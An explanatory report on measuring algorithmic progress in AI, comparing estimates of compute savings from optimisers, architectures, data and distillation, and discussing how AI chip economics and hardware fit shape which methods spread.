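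The winner, Distributed Shampoo, was about 28 per cent faster on average than a well-tuned standard algorithm. The table shows each time as a share of the time allowed.

| Task | Standard algorithm | Distributed Shampoo | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting properties of molecules | 0.42 | 0.18 | 57% |
| Classifying images (Vision Transformer) | 0.91 | 0.43 | 53% |
| Reconstructing MRI scans | 0.23 | 0.15 | 35% |
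| Predicting clicks on advertisements | 0.94 | 0.65 | 31% |
| Recognising speech (Conformer) | 0.90 | 0.78 | 13% |
| Translating text | 0.86 | 0.80 | 7% |
| Recognising speech (DeepSpeech) | 0.65 | 0.62 | 5% |
| Classifying images (convolutional network) | Not reliably reached | Not reliably reached | – |

This competition is the best evidence here that one method can help on very different tasks, because the researchers trained every network from scratch and changed only the algorithm. Distributed Shampoo saved time on all seven tasks where a comparison was possible. But the saving ranged from 5 to 57 per cent, so a developer who had tested it only on molecules would have greatly overestimated the time it would save on speech. It was the fastest entry on only two of the eight tasks, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the fastest. The teams also knew the eight tasks when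 they designed their algorithms, although the organisers tested the algorithms on altered versions of most of the tasks too.

None of the eight was a language model like those behind ChatGPT. A later version of the benchmark, described in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026), adds one. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) also includes language models, though only small ones. It compares Muon, a newer optimiser, with the widely used AdamW on two language tasks and two image tasks. Given the same amount of data, Muon had the lower loss on all four, by 3 to 4 per cent for language and 17 to 22 per cent for images, averaged over training. Given the same amount of time, its final loss was about 40 per cent lower on images, but it no longer had an advantage on language because its extra calculations slow each training step.

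### Abilities that rise together

There is also evidence from finished models. Epoch AI compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks covering different kinds of ability, and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and found that all 28 pairs of eight benchmarks were positively correlated. Psychologists see the same pattern in human test scores and summarise it with a single factor of general intelligence, g.

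*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a way to give each AI model a similar number. It predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Fitted to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, the formula explains an average of 71 per cent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 per cent on those with more than 40.

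Some of the remaining variation is systematic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability number predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* identifies a possible second factor, on which a model scores highly if it is good at working through long tasks with tools but weak at vision and, apparently, mathematics. The statistical evidence for this factor is borderline. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one earlier study, from 2023, found three main factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another found only one.

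Some of the correlation also comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task. If every company improved its models on everything each year, scores on two benchmarks would be strongly correlated even if the best programming model in any given year was no better than its rivals at mathematics.

Even a correlation among models of the same age wouldn't show that methods transfer. A company with a larger budget can train a larger model, which is better at most things without any new method. It can also buy programming exercises to improve one score and mathematics problems to improve another, then release both improvements in the same model. The wide range of abilities that appeared as OpenAI's pretraining loss fell doesn't show that methods transfer either, because better methods and more compute both lowered the loss.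 To isolate a method's effect, researchers have to train the same model with and without it, as Narang and colleagues did.

### The methods people remember

Deep-learning methods look more general in hindsight than they usually are, because people mostly remember the ones that spread. Narang and colleagues observe that the proposals researchers adopt tend to be those that reliably help on a wide variety of tasks. By Zhao and colleagues' count, only about five of the more than 40 changes in the 2021 study brought a meaningful improvement. Someone who looked only at those five would conclude that improvements to the Transformer usually work in other people's code, even though roughly seven in eight of the proposed changes did not.

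Successful methods also become part of the standard design. SwiGLU and another 2021 success, a simpler way to keep the numbers inside a network at a steady scale, are now used in many open models, including Meta's Llama 2 and 3. Zhao and colleagues' unmodified model already contained both. A new method now has to improve on a design that includes the earlier successes, which is a harder test than those methods faced.

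If a laboratory has a method that saves a tenth of the compute, the record of all published methods is a better guide to how widely the method will help than the history of the Transformer. The laboratory's own tests are some evidence, especially if it has tried the method at several sizes. But it ran them in its own code with its own settings, and Narang and colleagues found that methods invented in the codebase they were using were among the few that worked. A rival that reads the laboratory's paper may therefore save much less than a tenth, or nothing.

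Publication can still be important when few methods spread to other tasks, because one that does can matter more than all the others combined. Such a method is also hard to recognise early. When the Transformer's inventors published it in 2017, they had results for translation and for analysing the grammar of English sentences. They hoped to try it on images and sound but had no results for either, or for proteins.

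## How much algorithms have improved, and how far the gain depends on scale

Most published changes to the Transformer bring little improvement in other people's code, yet training a language model to a given standard now takes much less compute. According to a review by Epoch AI, estimates of the saving range from a factor of 1.1 a year to a factor of 300. The estimates differ partly because they are uncertain and partly because researchers have measured different things. A laboratory deciding whether to publish needs to distinguish between these measures, because some of the gains go only to developers with very large budgets.

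### Measuring the saving

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a result and find the least compute anyone needed to reach it each year. Hernandez and Brown did this in 2020 for AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. By 2019, as Gundlach and colleagues recount, developers could match AlexNet with a forty-fourth of the compute, which means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. The comparison is clean because the images and the target stayed the same, but it covers only one task.

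Language models have no target that lasts so long, since a test that challenged GPT-2 is too easy for its successors. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues instead gathered results from hundreds of models and fitted a scaling law with a time term:

L = E + (A / N^α) · e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) · e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

L is the loss, E the part of it that no model can remove, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, Y the year and Y₀ the base year. A, B, α and β are the constants of an ordinary scaling law. This version adds a and b, which set how much more effective each parameter and each token becomes every year as methods improve.

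A made-up example shows how to convert a fit like this into a saving in compute. Suppose the removable part of the loss falls with compute C as C^−0.05, and each year's methods cut it by 5 per cent at the same compute. To get the same cut without better methods, a developer would have to multiply compute by (1/0.95)^(1/0.05), or about 2.8. With an exponent of 0.07, the multiple is only about 2.1. Small errors in the exponent therefore cause large errors in the estimated rate of progress.

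Ho and colleagues, who looked only at pretraining, concluded that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year and about 22,000 from 2012 to 2023. They found that growth in compute itself had contributed more to better performance.

Developers' budgets and methods improved over the same years, so their effects are hard to separate, and a bigger collection of models wouldn't necessarily fix this. The fit also assumes that every developer has equally good methods in any given year, which is false. Epoch AI's reviewer, who worked on the 2024 paper, reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. The reviewer calls the argument potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

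### Adding up the known improvements

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the factor of 22,000 by testing the improvements themselves. They replaced components of a small modern Transformer with older ones and found that no single improvement saved as much as a factor of 2 in compute. The biggest savings came from the optimiser and from normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network at a steady scale. Common schedules for changing the learning rate during training made almost no difference. They measured a factor of 7.9 between an LSTM and a modern Transformer. Multiplying this by published estimates for improvements they did not test (2 for mixture-of-experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens) gives about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

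A saving that grows with compute could close the gap. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss that very small networks can reach, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss that takes larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves for both architectures to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the budget of a notable model in 2023, and combined the result with their calculation for the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' scaling advice to Chinchilla's.

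| Change | Saving at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | In doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 8.5 |
| Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 1.9 |
| All the others they counted | 2.6× | 1.4 |
| Together | about 3,360× | 11.7 |

Two changes, one from 2017 and the other from 2022, account for 88 per cent of the total, counted in doublings because the factors multiply. Over the same period, the budgets of notable models grew about fourfold a year. If this account is right, much of what Ho and colleagues recorded as a steady flow of new methods was really growth in budgets. The total of 3,360 works out at a factor of 2.1 a year and is still 6.5 times short of 22,000. Better data and tokenisers could fill part of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues left them out because the published estimates of their effects were too uncertain.

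The 352 depends on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude short of the budgets in question. Over that range, the measured difference in exponents makes the Transformer's advantage about 87 times larger. That figure would be about 28 if the difference were a quarter smaller and about 270 if it were a quarter larger. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference by that much, the two changes still made up most of the total in doublings, so their ranking is more robust than the total.

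Another problem is that researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and very little time learning how to train large LSTMs. Better settings might improve the LSTM's curve. They made a large difference for SGD, an old optimiser that researchers long thought much worse than the newer Adam for training Transformers. A 2025 study found that the right settings almost closed the gap.

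Other evidence on whether scaling exponents differ between model designs is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models that also found Transformers improving faster with scale than LSTMs, but they cite two other studies that found little change in exponents between designs. Their own exponent for Transformers, 0.093, falls within an independent estimate of 0.092 to 0.106. The Transformer's advantage seems fairly likely to grow with compute, though the estimated factor at 10²² FLOP could easily be wrong by several times.

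The gains from most of the smaller changes to the Transformer did not grow with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of them together, the network's loss fell with compute at almost the same rate as before. In their experiments the gap between Adam and SGD was also about the same at every size.

Some savings shrink as models grow. Wen, Hall, Ma and Liang (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten optimisers after tuning each one carefully at several model sizes. Earlier papers had claimed that newer optimisers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that the best were 1.4 times as fast in models with 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast in models with 1.2 billion. A laboratory that tested one of these on the smaller models would expect to save 29 per cent of its compute, but would save only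 about 9 per cent on the larger ones.

### Progress at the frontier

The most capable models now differ from their predecessors in much more than architecture, and loss doesn't capture all of the difference. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, therefore estimates progress from the single capability number it gives each model. It relates that number, C_m, to training compute, F:

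C_m = k · log F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute for a fixed recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe, including its data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

To estimate k, the researchers needed models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. They had enough data on three families, Meta's LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so compute requirements fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

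The estimate depends heavily on which model family is used. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 a year, Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. A low k means that extra compute added little capability, so the formula attributes more of the observed improvement to the recipe. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no good reason to drop it. When they tracked the models with the best recipes at each date instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9.

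The newer estimate of six is about twice Ho and colleagues' figure, but the two measure different things. The newer one uses benchmark scores from a later period, when developers were working hard on post-training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving to reasoning models helped about as much as using ten times the pretraining compute, although those models also cost much more to run.

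### Catching up with an earlier model

Matching last year's best model is easier than building it was. A developer catching up knows that the result is possible, may have read how the leader achieved it, and can train on the older model's outputs. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, measured this catch-up progress separately in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*.

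The method resembles Hernandez and Brown's. The researcher took a dozen scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and for each score listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any model before them. A line fitted to those models' release dates and compute gave the yearly rate at which the compute needed to reach that score fell. For models released between March 2023 and September 2025, the median rate was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the researcher's trust in each line was almost 60-fold.

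The individual lines ranged from a factor of 2 a year to a factor of 30,000. One commenter thought this suggested the method was unreliable, and blamed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1. Their developers had apparently used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient training, which would make any ordinary successor look like a breakthrough. When the researcher removed both models, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter accepted that the result did not depend on those two models.

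Still, the commenter had a point. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week after xAI released Grok 3. Claude scored at the same level on the index and, by the available estimates, used much less compute. The difference arose because xAI had been less efficient, not because training methods improved tenfold in a week.

A comparison between two of Alibaba's models is easier to interpret. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better on the tests the researcher compared and used about a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model reasons at length before answering and uses so many more tokens that it costs more to run, which offsets some of the saving in training.

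Taking other work into account, the researcher estimated an overall gain of 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. Although the researcher and the commenter had argued about method, their forecasts for the following year were close. The commenter's amounted to a 13-fold fall in the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model, and the researcher's to a 20-fold fall.

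*The Price of Progress* (2025), another paper by Gundlach and others, found that the price of achieving a given benchmark result had fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. This estimate accounts for the extra tokens that newer models use, which comparisons of price per token miss. Algorithmic improvements accounted for a fall of about 3-fold a year when the paper considered only open models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that most of this comes from distillation, since each new large model lets developers train a better small one.

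Meanwhile, the best available result has become more expensive, because training compute has grown much faster than chips have become cheaper, and because reasoning models use more compute per answer. Matching last year's best result can become several times cheaper in the same year that achieving the new best becomes several times more expensive.

### Why the estimates disagree

A year of algorithmic progress can correctly be measured as 3-fold, 20-fold or 1.5-fold, depending on how a model is trained and at what scale. For example, a leading company might use 100 units of compute to train a model. A year later, its own better methods could let it train an equally good one from scratch with 33 units, a 3-fold gain. A rival could do it with 5 units by training a small model on the first model's answers, a 20-fold gain. A university group that works with tiny models might find that the year's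 new methods cut the compute it needs by a third, a 1.5-fold gain.

| Estimate | Years | Yearly factor | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | 1.7 | Compute to match AlexNet on images |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.8 | Compute for a given language-model loss |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.1 | Known improvements, extrapolated from small runs |
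| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Recent models | 6 (1 to 50) | Compute for a given capability, from frontier models |
| *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | Least compute to match an earlier model |
| *The Price of Progress* | Recent models | 3 | Price of using open models, after removing hardware |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three similar estimates of yearly algorithmic progress have little to do with one another. Growing budgets may explain much of Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.8-fold, distillation may explain most of the 3-fold estimate in *The Price of Progress*, and Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4-fold probably includes work on hardware and data. The essay's own guess is that improvements to the learning algorithm itself, leaving aside the Transformer and Chinchilla, total less than 10-fold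 since 2018.

The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a laboratory worried about how soon others will match its current model. The frontier rate matters more for predicting when anyone will build something new, but it is much harder to measure.

### How much of the progress is better data

Epoch AI's reviewer estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent range of 2-fold to 50-fold. The reviewer says this rate should seem odd, because it implies that the recipe for DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, is about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. The two networks differ in many details, but nothing in their designs suggests so large a gain.

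Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that the missing improvement comes mostly from better training data. Forecasters often use "algorithms" to cover any progress that compute doesn't explain. Since 2019 developers have moved from training on lightly filtered web pages to training on text they select, rewrite or generate. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning.

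Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from better data with the gains from better training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public collection of text and an open recipe for building and training a model, from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's. They trained models on combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Losses on different collections aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, six years of improvements in data cut the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, while improvements in recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

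If the savings from data and recipe multiplied, using both would cut compute by a factor of 44, but Patel and Han measured a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. They describe the gains as mostly independent because the sum of a data effect and a recipe effect predicts 88 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores. But effects can add in benchmark scores without the compute savings multiplying, which seems to be the case here.

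The choice of benchmark also matters. One newer collection, the Pile, did worse than the 2019 text it followed. It includes patents, court opinions, scientific papers and computer code, and Patel and Han suspect that these do little to help models answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A programming test might have ranked the collections differently.

They are also cautious about applying the result to large models. A small network has little capacity to spare, so it gains a lot when a developer removes poor text. A large one can absorb far more text, and a developer that filters harshly may run out and have to repeat it. Better training recipes may help large models more than the experiment suggests, because many of these recipes exist to stop large training runs from failing. A change that does nothing for a model trained on a few chips may make a run on 100,000 chips possible.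 There are few measurements at larger compute budgets. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another, although the creators of the comparison claimed a 10-fold gain for their own new collection.

Better data and scale-dependent methods probably both matter, but nobody has measured how much each contributes in the largest models. Epoch AI makes a good case that better data explains progress in the year before its review, when models improved a lot without much growth in training compute. Methods whose value depends on growing compute can't easily explain that improvement.

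The balance may be changing again. Beren noted in 2025 that large laboratories had started adopting bigger changes to the Transformer and that Muon was beginning to displace AdamW. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell steeply in 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company credits this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, which leaves the contribution of methods unclear. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes loss as a common measure across developers. Microsoft has already reported a figure for MAI-2 Base, which Zvi quotes as 0.819 on OpenAI's test sample, close to the figure for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If companies also published the training compute behind these figures, outsiders could compare their efficiency without relying on benchmarks.

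The role of data also limits what rivals can gain from reading a paper. They can copy a published rule for filtering web pages, but learning that a collection of expert-written problems helped doesn't give them the collection.

### Small and large developers

If a method's value grows with compute, a small laboratory may gain less than a large one from the same paper. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the algorithmic improvements they counted since 2012 might reduce the compute needed only 20-fold, compared with 3,360-fold at 2023 compute budgets. The 20-fold reduction is smaller than the 32-fold gain they attribute to better hardware over a decade.

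The contrast is less dramatic for real companies, which use far more than 10¹⁶ operations, an amount an ordinary laptop could perform in about three hours. Suppose a leading company publishes a new method whose advantage grows as quickly as the Transformer's did, by a factor of 2.4 for every tenfold increase in compute. If the method makes the leader's compute 14 times as effective, a developer with a thousandth of the leader's budget gains nothing, because 2.4³ is about 14. A developer with a tenth of the budget still gains almost 6-fold. Publishing would mainly help the few rivals that can already afford very large runs.

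Not every algorithmic improvement favours the developers with the most compute. The optimisers that Wen and colleagues tested helped small models most, and careful data selection may do the same. Distillation is especially useful to followers, who can train their own models on the outputs of one they couldn't have afforded to train.

A small company may also find efficient methods of its own. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) claims that the firm matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $500,000. The firm then trained a model with ten times as much compute and says this model had lower loss than every publicly available open base model. These are the company's own figures, and a comparison with open models doesn't show that Magic is ahead of OpenAI's or Anthropic's private work. If the figures hold up, a small budget is less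 of an obstacle to discovering good methods than the extrapolations from LSTMs suggest.

If a laboratory's new method saves 10 per cent of the compute, the way that saving changes with model size therefore suggests who would benefit from the paper. If the method saved 5 per cent on a model two sizes smaller and the saving is still rising with size, most of the benefit would go to the laboratory's largest competitors. If it saved 30 per cent on the smaller model, it could be almost worthless to those competitors but still help a university that trains small models.

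## The economics of AI hardware

A method that helps only in very large training runs is useless to a developer who can't get the chips for them. The amount of computing a budget buys depends on engineering and on how many other customers share the cost of that engineering.

### Costs that come before the first sale

A chip company spends heavily before it sells anything. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer at companies with tens of thousands of employees, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, sends its designs to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which also makes chips for Google, Amazon and AMD. TSMC relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A leading-edge plant costs tens of billions of dollars, and most of that cost stays the same even if the plant runs at half capacity.

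Software is a fixed cost too, because it is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to include with each additional chip. Nvidia, for example, introduced CUDA, its tools for programming graphics processors (GPUs), in 2007 and has kept extending them.

Nvidia is spreading these costs over more sales. In the year to October 2025, its revenue rose by 62 per cent, while its operating expenses, which include research and design, rose by 36 per cent (NVIDIA, 2025). As a share of revenue, those expenses fell from 12 per cent to 10 per cent. For the quarter ending in January 2027, the company expects about $11 billion of expenses on $130 billion of revenue, or between 8 and 9 per cent.

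Suppose a company has a chip that costs $4,000 to make. For $12 billion, it could develop a successor that costs $6,000 to make and does three times the work (these numbers are invented). Without it, customers would need three old chips, which cost $12,000 to make, to do the work of one new chip.

| Successors sold | Cost of developing and making them | Cost of the same work on old chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
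| 100,000 | $12.6 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 1 million | $18 billion | $12 billion |
| 2 million | $24 billion | $24 billion |
| 10 million | $72 billion | $120 billion |

A big market makes computing cheaper mainly by making the next chip design worth paying for. Below 2 million sales, the successor isn't worth developing. At 10 million, it cuts the cost of computing by 40 per cent. Doubling sales from there would save only $600 of each chip's $7,200 cost, because development accounts for only $1,200 of it.

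### The loop between demand and cheaper computing

The loop begins with an AI product that people will pay for. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A company growing like that rents more chips, and its cloud suppliers order more from Nvidia. Nvidia uses the income to design the next generation and reserve factory capacity. The new chips lower the cost of computing, which makes some unprofitable uses of AI profitable. For example, if checking a contract is worth $1 to a customer but takes $2 of computing, nobody will sell the service until the cost has more than halved.

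Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, claimed in November 2025 that "We've entered the virtuous cycle of AI". The following year's figures fit his description, though he had a commercial interest in making the claim. Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue rose from $51.2 billion to $107.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Its newest platform, Vera Rubin, earned nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments.

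In the short run, higher demand makes computing more expensive. Factories can't expand in a few months, so customers bid against each other for existing chips. Hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30 per cent between the start of 2026 and May, an increase Epoch AI attributes largely to Anthropic and OpenAI. The loop lowers prices only after new designs and new capacity arrive, which takes years.

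### How fast chips are improving

Epoch AI estimates price-performance by dividing the combined speed of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 49 per cent more performance each year after inflation (90 per cent confidence interval: 36 to 66 per cent), which is a doubling every 1.7 years. Price-performance rose only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, while buyers were mostly ordering the H100, and then roughly doubled in a year as they moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

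Over a longer period, progress has been slower. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years since the early 2010s. Chip prices are a poor guide to this trend. Nvidia's H100 cost six times as much in 2022 as its P100 had in 2016, but did 17 times as much computation per dollar.

Smaller transistors explain part of the improvement, since they let manufacturers fit more arithmetic units on a chip. Epoch AI estimates that the raw number of operations per second has risen by around 20 per cent a year. Circuits specialised for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, have added a lot more. An ordinary unit needs an instruction for each small calculation, while Nvidia's tensor cores multiply whole blocks of numbers with a single instruction. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices.

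Designers have also made chips faster by using numbers with fewer bits. As a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed. An H100 can do about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second, and about 990 trillion 16-bit ones in its tensor cores. By that rule, the shorter numbers account for a factor of 2 in the 15-fold difference, and the tensor cores for most of the rest. The number format therefore affects any measured trend. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman found that 16-bit performance grew 36 per cent a year, and says that tensor cores and formats optimised for machine learning brought further gains.

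Epoch AI estimates that machine-learning performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015 from all these sources combined. Over a decade, that compounds to a factor of about 110, while 20 per cent annual growth gives only about 6. If both estimates are right, matrix circuits and shorter numbers together supplied the remaining factor of 18. Going from 32 bits to 8 or 4 would provide a factor of 4 to 8 of that. Developers have little or no room left to shrink the formats, so chip designers can't repeat this gain.

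The 49 per cent estimate largely excludes gains from lower-precision arithmetic, because Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits it works with. A chip that does 4-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 8-bit arithmetic therefore scores the same at either precision. The estimate uses peak speeds from specification sheets, which real programs seldom reach. It also leaves out improvements in memory and in the links between chips, which matter a great deal when a model is answering users. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

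Leading chips have also become about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, doubling their efficiency roughly every two years. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 from 2020, a slightly slower improvement of 32 per cent a year.

### Spending and better chips

Bigger budgets explain more of the growth in compute than better chips do. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). For the whole year, Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. That is roughly three times what the four spent two years earlier, and most of it is for AI, according to *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (International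 Business Times, 2026). Much of Nvidia's revenue comes from these budgets, so adding the two would count the same dollars twice.

Dividing the growth in compute by the growth in spending gives the growth that comes from cheaper computing. The table shows this figure for all AI chips sold, the largest AI supercomputers and the training runs of the leading language models. The supercomputer figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and the others from Epoch AI. The last column gives growth in doublings.

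| | Compute, yearly growth | Spending, yearly growth | Compute per dollar, yearly growth | Share of growth from spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All AI chips sold | 2.5× | 1.7× | 1.49× | 57% |
| Largest AI supercomputers | 2.5× | 1.9× | 1.3× | 70% |
| Frontier training runs | 5× | 3.5× | 1.4× | 78% |

The estimates cover different years, so small differences between the rows mean little. The 1.7 for chips sold comes from dividing 2.5 by 1.49. It agrees well with the big cloud companies' capital spending, which has been growing by 70 per cent a year.

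Training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, partly because they last longer and partly because the leading developers have taken a bigger share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. If the two quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, a 20 per cent share would become about 80 per cent within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's stock of chips.

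### Methods that suit the chips

Researchers also choose methods to suit the chips they have. *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), an essay by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, uses the phrase for cases where an idea wins because it fits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are one of her examples, since researchers had the main ideas decades before they had suitable machines. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 conventional processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two such cores and four GPUs, chips originally built for video game graphics.

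Software strengthens the hardware lottery. Engineers write optimised code, called kernels, for each common operation in a neural network. In an essay on diminishing returns in machine learning, Brian points out that researchers then concentrate on operations that already have fast kernels. A new operation may look slow only because nobody has spent months optimising it.

The Transformer suits GPUs particularly well. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory, so it stays busy only if the program reuses each number many times. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers takes about 1,400 operations per byte moved, which is more than enough. Multiplying one such matrix by a single vector takes about one operation per byte, so the chip runs at less than half a per cent of its peak speed. In training, a Transformer processes all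 the tokens of a text together, as large matrix multiplications. An LSTM has to finish each token before starting the next, so its work is much closer to multiplying a matrix by a single vector. Developers can partly compensate by training an LSTM on many texts at once.

The Transformer happened to suit the available hardware, but that doesn't fully explain its success. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM by number of operations, which doesn't penalize the LSTM for using the chip poorly, and the Transformer's loss still fell faster as compute grew. Hardware may have determined how soon developers adopted the Transformer and how much effort they put into refining it.

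Researchers have also redesigned algorithms to suit a chip's memory. Ordinary attention writes its relevance scores to the chip's main memory as one large table, then reads the table back. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues published FlashAttention, which gets the same answer without storing the full table. It works through the table in blocks that fit in the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units, and keeps running totals so it can correct the weights with each new block. During training, the program recalculates any block it needs again.

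In one test on an A100, this raised the number of operations by 13 per cent, from 66.6 billion to 75.2 billion, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 gigabytes to 4.4 and running time from 41.7 milliseconds to 7.3. FlashAttention is slightly worse than the method it replaced when measured by operations alone, so an estimate of algorithmic progress based on training compute would miss its benefit.

Chip designers also respond to new methods. After developers learned to train networks with less precise numbers, designers made chips that process such numbers faster. This is a real example of what the hypothetical 4-bit method illustrated. The hardware a method needs also affects how quickly it spreads once published. Nvidia's chips supply about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, so a rival that reads about a kernel written for them probably already owns or rents the right hardware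 and can use the code at once. A method that needs an unusual chip would spread much more slowly.

### AI that improves its own use of hardware

In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers on average 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide. It also found a 23 per cent speed-up for a matrix-multiplication kernel used in training Google's Gemini models, which cut their total training time by 1 per cent. It sped up a version of FlashAttention by as much as 32.5 per cent and found a small simplification to a circuit in one of Google's forthcoming chips.

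This is feedback in the strict sense, because Gemini models helped to reduce the time needed to train Gemini models. The effect was small. Making a kernel 23 per cent faster cuts total training time by only 1 per cent if the kernel took about a twentieth of that time. When training compute is growing fivefold a year, a 1 per cent saving equals a little over two days of growth. The financial gains are less trivial. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned computing power equal to about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025. If the 0.7 per cent applies to those chips, the scheduling rule added computing power equal to 35,000 H100s, which would have cost about $900 million at the 2025 price of $26,000 each.

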